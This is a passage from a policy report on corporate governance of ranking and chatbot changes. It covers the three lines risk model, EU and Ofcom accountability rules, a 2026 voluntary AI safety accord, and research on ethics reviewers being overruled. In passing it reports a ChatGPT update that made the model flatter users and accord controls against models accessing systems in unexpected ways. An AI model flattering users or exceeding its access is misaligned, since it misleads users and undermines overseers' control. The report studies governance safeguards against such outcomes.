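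Schuett argues that the model would help AI companies find risks that nobody manages because two teams each assume the other is managing them. It would also give directors another source of information inside the company, which they need because they work part-time and know mostly what the executives they oversee tell them. An outside auditor can't fully replace this source, because outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and an audit usually covers only one moment.

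Schuett argues that splitting final responsibility between two executives is often unwise, because each can leave it to the other. Schuett also recommends that a large company expand the work of its existing risk team, which usually deals with lawsuits and reputation, instead of creating a separate team for AI. Ethics and technical safety teams could do second-line work, but Schuett would generally not assign it to them because they rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk. Excluding them is debatable for chatbots and feeds, where the integrity team may be the only group that knows what to look for.

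The model leaves open who may block a launch. The second line is supposed to challenge decisions, and Schuett counts a legal team as second line only if it supports the first line and has no power to make decisions. A team that approves launches shares responsibility for them, so someone else must check its work. A company that wants a veto must therefore decide separately who holds it and who can overrule it.

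### One weight change, from proposal to audit

In an earlier example, a team raised the weight of a comment from 2 to 4, and a test showed 0.5% more visits and 3% more reported posts. Schuett doesn't discuss ranking weights, but a company could adapt the three lines to this change as follows.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Product manager | States the purpose and the metrics before the test | Old and new weights, expected effects, manager's name |
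| Challenge | Risk team, with integrity specialists | Asks what people are reporting and who is affected | Each objection and the reply |
| Decision | Product executive | Launches, rejects or retests the change | Who decided, and why |
| Block | Experiment review board | Stops the launch if a guardrail metric crosses its limit | The limit and the measured result |
| Appeal | Chief executive | May lift the block, and must tell the board of directors | Written reasons |
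| Later check | Internal audit | Compares the forecast with the result a year later | The difference, and any repair |

If the limit for reports were a rise of 2%, the review board would block the change. The product executive might appeal, arguing that comments rose by 5%, so reports per comment fell by about 2%. The integrity specialists might reply that users still saw more posts they wanted to report. Both statements could be true, and the choice between them depends on what the company wants the feed to do. The procedure leaves that choice to a named person, who must write down the reason. OpenAI, by contrast, has never said who approved the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

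The review board, rather than the product team, should set the limit for the team's guardrail metric, since the team could choose a limit that its own changes will pass. The board also sees every launch, so it could set a limit for the whole year to keep small increases from adding up unnoticed.

Internal audit could examine a random sample of launches rather than all of them, plus every launch for which the chief executive lifted a block. It could use holdout groups where they exist. It should also check whether staff split a large change into several small ones to avoid review.

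### What European and British rules require

European law already requires one of these roles. Under Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, very large platforms and search engines must set up a compliance function that is independent of their operations, with "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the company's management body. *DSA Recital 99*, part of the law's explanatory introduction, adds that the head of compliance should report directly to management, including about any failure to comply. Prighter also reproduces a matching duty in the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on the market power of the largest platforms.

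Compliance officers monitor whether the company obeys the law, which is a narrower question than whether a product serves its stated purpose. An officer could object to a new ranking weight because nobody had assessed how it would affect teenagers. But if an adequate assessment existed, the officer would have little basis for objecting that the weight rewarded quarrels. A routine veto over launches might also conflict with the officer's independence, because approving changes every day is arguably an operational task.

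British rules put more emphasis on individuals. In its consultation on illegal content, the regulator Ofcom proposed that every online service name a person accountable to the service's most senior governance body for meeting its duties, and Ofcom later included this in its codes. The code for services that carry users' content also covers written statements of what each senior manager is responsible for. For large services with several kinds of risk, Ofcom recommends independent assurance that safety measures work, an arrangement that closely resembles the third line. An existing internal audit team can provide this assurance, and either the governing body or an audit committee has to consider the findings.

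Ofcom based these measures on practice in industries with more experience of managing risk. It wrote in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) that it was not satisfied that governance in the technology sector was "universally good enough".

The first year's paperwork supported that view. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments*, published in December 2025, covers 104 records and lists risk governance among five areas that need improvement. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, 69 of the 104 did not name the person responsible for the assessment. The trade association techUK called stronger internal governance one of Ofcom's clearest messages. Some of the companies may have had a responsible manager and left the name off the form. But without a name, the regulator does not know whom to question about how the company reached its conclusions.

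Ofcom (2025) told providers to confirm a name when they submitted their 2026 assessments, due by the end of July. It plans to report on their progress in the first half of 2027. Its pressure has had some effect on the assessments. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that the regulator raised serious concerns with 11 platforms about their first assessments, and that all 11 sent revised versions or more information.

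Companies must also update an assessment before they make any significant change to a service's design or operation. This could bring the named person into launch decisions, depending on what counts as significant. Doubling a ranking weight may affect what millions of people see, but engineers could do it in four steps and treat each as routine tuning. A company could avoid this by defining significance by the total measured effect on users over a year instead of the size of each edit.

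### What six AI companies agreed to in December 2026

In the United States, similar roles are now part of a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they promised that by the end of the year each would have its own team and an outside auditor to "monitor model safety".

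Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as having four layers. These layers correspond only partly to the three lines.

| Layer | Deadline | Nearest part of the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Plan by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | First line |
| Internal monitoring team | 31 December | Second line |
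| External auditor | Hired by 31 December | External assurance providers, which the model includes alongside the three lines |
| Independent board committee | Companies aim to hold a meeting by 31 January | Governing body |

The accord includes no separate layer for internal audit, though some of the six companies already have an internal audit department. Without internal audit, the board committee would depend on executives and on an outside firm that sees the company only occasionally. The accord also includes the kind of separate AI team that Schuett advised large companies not to create, although a new team may be better than none at a company whose risk managers know little about AI.

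Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The published terms also address a different problem from the one in this report, since the controls are meant to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A chatbot could pass that check while its makers tuned it to increase daily visits. The new teams and auditors might still help audit objectives, because they will need access to training records and launch decisions, and a company could later widen their task.

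### Do these roles work?

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Researchers can't easily assign companies to different structures at random, and companies apply the model in different ways. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units reported a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, but the sample was small and the study measured perceptions. The model is popular, and companies that used it have had scandals, but both facts are weak evidence about whether it works.

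Research on technology companies has focused on the people who raise objections. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers and often said they wanted to help. Difficulties began when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics workers generally had no authority to require a change. Morgan (a pseudonym), a former engineer and ethics worker, said that "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch.

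Timing made a large difference. Interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea, but teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before the deadline, when the only choices left were a hurried repair or a delay. An experiment review board that learns of a change only when the test results arrive would have the same problem, which is a reason to include the challenge before the test as well as after.

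Ethics workers also had to meet a higher standard of proof than product teams. One interviewee, James, had interned at a company that depended on engagement. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by letting harmful content spread than by slowing it down, and he never saw any concrete enough. A change that raises visits needs only a good two-week test. If an objection to it needs proof of harm months later, most objections will fail whether or not they are right.

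Frequent reorganisation made matters worse. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Others lost the personal contacts they relied on for influence. Some felt that speaking up put their careers at risk. Dave, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left partly because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a product, with no protection if they resented it.

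Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have had worse experiences than the rest, or may have been the ones secure enough to talk. Their findings are consistent with a survey they cite of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had at least once made recommendations that the company did not carry out. That figure does not measure the share of recommendations that companies ignored.

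An earlier study by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd was based on interviews with 17 "ethics owners", people whose job is to deal with ethics inside a technology company. As summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), it found that their work was limited by what the market would allow. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) goes further and argues that companies absorb ethics into their existing business strategy. Its main example is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Ali and colleagues reject the idea that such work is only for show, because their interviewees sometimes got products changed, although success depended on persuasion and luck rather than on any rule.

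Three cases described earlier suggest what can happen when specialists have no veto. Facebook set a condition for extending a fix for false content, Instagram reportedly refused to switch on break reminders by default, and OpenAI launched a flattering update that some staff had reportedly thought seemed off.

In the Facebook case, Anna Stepanov took her request to Mark Zuckerberg himself. Direct access to a chief executive is of limited use if the chief executive applies the same launch criterion as the product team. This is why the three lines model has auditors report to the board. Even that may not be enough at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and the directors can't easily overrule him.

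These cases can't show how often specialists are overruled. Staff whose advice was ignored have more reason to testify or talk to reporters than staff whose advice was followed, and a harmful change that never launched leaves no scandal to investigate. Being overruled isn't always a sign of failure either, since a team that wins every argument may be raising only easy objections. To judge the arrangement, a company would have to record every objection and whether it was accepted, then compare the objections with what later happened to users.

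### Independence, speed and shared responsibility

People disagree about whether reviewers should work inside the product team. An independent reviewer may not understand why a harmless-looking weight matters, or may object to something that users like. A reviewer on the team understands such details but wants the team to succeed, and may need its manager's support for a promotion. Critics of the three lines model, whose arguments Schuett summarises, see both problems in the second line, which is often too close to the people who earn the profits and often lacks the skill to challenge them.

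One compromise is to place reviewers in product teams but let someone outside those teams decide their pay, promotion and dismissal. They would attend the kind of early meetings where Ali and colleagues' interviewees were most useful, but their bonuses would not depend on the launch. They might still come to share their colleagues' outlook, so the company could move them to another team every year or two, though it would lose some of their knowledge.

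Siva, a director at a large technology company, also raised the objection about speed in his interview. He said that small teams could not keep auditing all of the company's products, and that launches already went through reviews with their own metrics. He may be right about full audits, but a company could staff a shorter check. Google launched 4,781 changes to its search engine in 2023. If reviewers spent four hours on each change and each worked 1,700 hours a year, Google would need about 11 of them. At 200 hours per change, it would need more than 560. It could instead give every change the four-hour check and also give the riskiest 5% the 200-hour one, which would take about 40 people.

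Requiring approval adds delays as well as salary costs. If a change waits two weeks for approval, its benefits arrive two weeks late, even if it is a safety repair. A veto can also discourage teams from proposing anything unusual. Clear limits reduce both problems, because a team whose change stays within them doesn't have to wait. Only changes that worsen a guardrail metric would still be delayed, and those delays are the easiest to justify.

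A more serious objection is that several checks can leave nobody feeling responsible. Schuett quotes critics who say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The product team may take less care because it expects the reviewers to find any problem, and the reviewers may take less care because they assume the team knows its product.

Additional checks also help less if they all use the same information. Suppose each of three checks catches a harmful change 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6.4% of harmful changes will get past all three. But if all three rely on one dashboard, and 30% of harmful changes don't show up on it, at least 30% will get through. Critics of the three lines model warn that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. A review board therefore needs its own access to raw test data and user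 complaints, and at least one metric that the product team did not choose.

Naming one accountable person deals with shared responsibility, but if that person can't stop a launch, the company has appointed someone to take the blame. Dave feared being put in this position. A sensible rule would be to hold people responsible only for decisions they had the power to change. In the comment weight example, the product executive would answer for launching it, the review board for the limit, and the chief executive for any exception.

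### Paying for more than growth

If product teams earn more by raising visits, reviewers will have to repeat the same arguments every quarter. Ali and colleagues report that companies tended to judge individuals by their contribution to "north star" metrics, so time spent on ethics could hurt a career. Dave remembered being told that everything would change if the chief executive ever made one of those metrics about ethics or fairness.

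Adding such a metric to the bonus formula is tricky because the formula then needs an exchange rate between metrics, just as a value model does. Suppose a team earns $1,000 for every 1% rise in visits and loses $100 for every 1% rise in reports. The change to the comment weight would earn the team $500 for visits and cost it $300 for reports, so the team would still gain $200 by launching it. The penalty would have to exceed about $167 per 1% before the team lost money. A company could instead pay no bonus for visits in any quarter when reports exceeded a limit.

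Any metric that affects pay becomes a target, so a team rewarded for fewer user reports could make the report button harder to find. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is hard, strong rewards for the first draw effort away from the second. Their result suggests that the best remedy may sometimes be to shrink the bonus for visits rather than add one for a poor measure of satisfaction. Companies should also keep some metrics out of pay, so that auditors have a measure that nobody has been trying to improve.

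Deferring bonuses would help with side effects that take time to appear. European rules make banks defer a large part of senior staff's bonuses for several years. A technology company could pay half of a launch bonus at once and the other half a year later only if users who received the changes were no less satisfied than those in a holdout group. This would work better for executives than for engineers, who may have changed teams by then and have little control over the combined result of hundreds of launches.

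A bonus for each launch would lead reviewers to approve too many, and a bonus for each block would lead them to find reasons to object. A fixed salary avoids both incentives, and managers could judge reviewers partly by how well their forecasts matched later results.

### Giving users a say

All of these people work for the company or its owners. Users supply most of the data but seldom choose the metric. Even when Facebook surveyed people for its "meaningful social interactions" metric, its staff decided how to turn the answers into points.

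A public vote is the most direct way to give users control, and Facebook once tried it for its site policies. The result was binding only if 30% of users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted (less than 0.1%), and Facebook abolished the procedure. Most people won't study a policy change for a service they use to see their friends' photos, and those who do are unlikely to be typical users.

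A panel of randomly chosen users would represent the others better. With 1,000 members, its answers to a yes-or-no question would usually be within about three percentage points of what all users would say, provided that most of those invited agreed to join. The company could pay members and have engineers explain the choices. The panel could decide questions of value that engineers have no special ability to answer, such as whether a fall in satisfaction among heavy users is acceptable if light users benefit, or how many more reported posts would be too many. It would not need to set ranking weights. The review board could then turn its answers into guardrail limits.

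Such a panel would have some of the weaknesses of internal reviewers. The company would choose the questions and could ignore the answers unless it had promised to explain any refusal in public. A panel of users would also leave out some of the people affected, such as someone who is slandered in a false post but has never opened the app, or young children, who can't easily sit on a panel. Members might also vote for features they enjoy now and regret later. Asking them to consider a year of use, and showing them evidence from holdout groups, would reduce that problem but not remove it.
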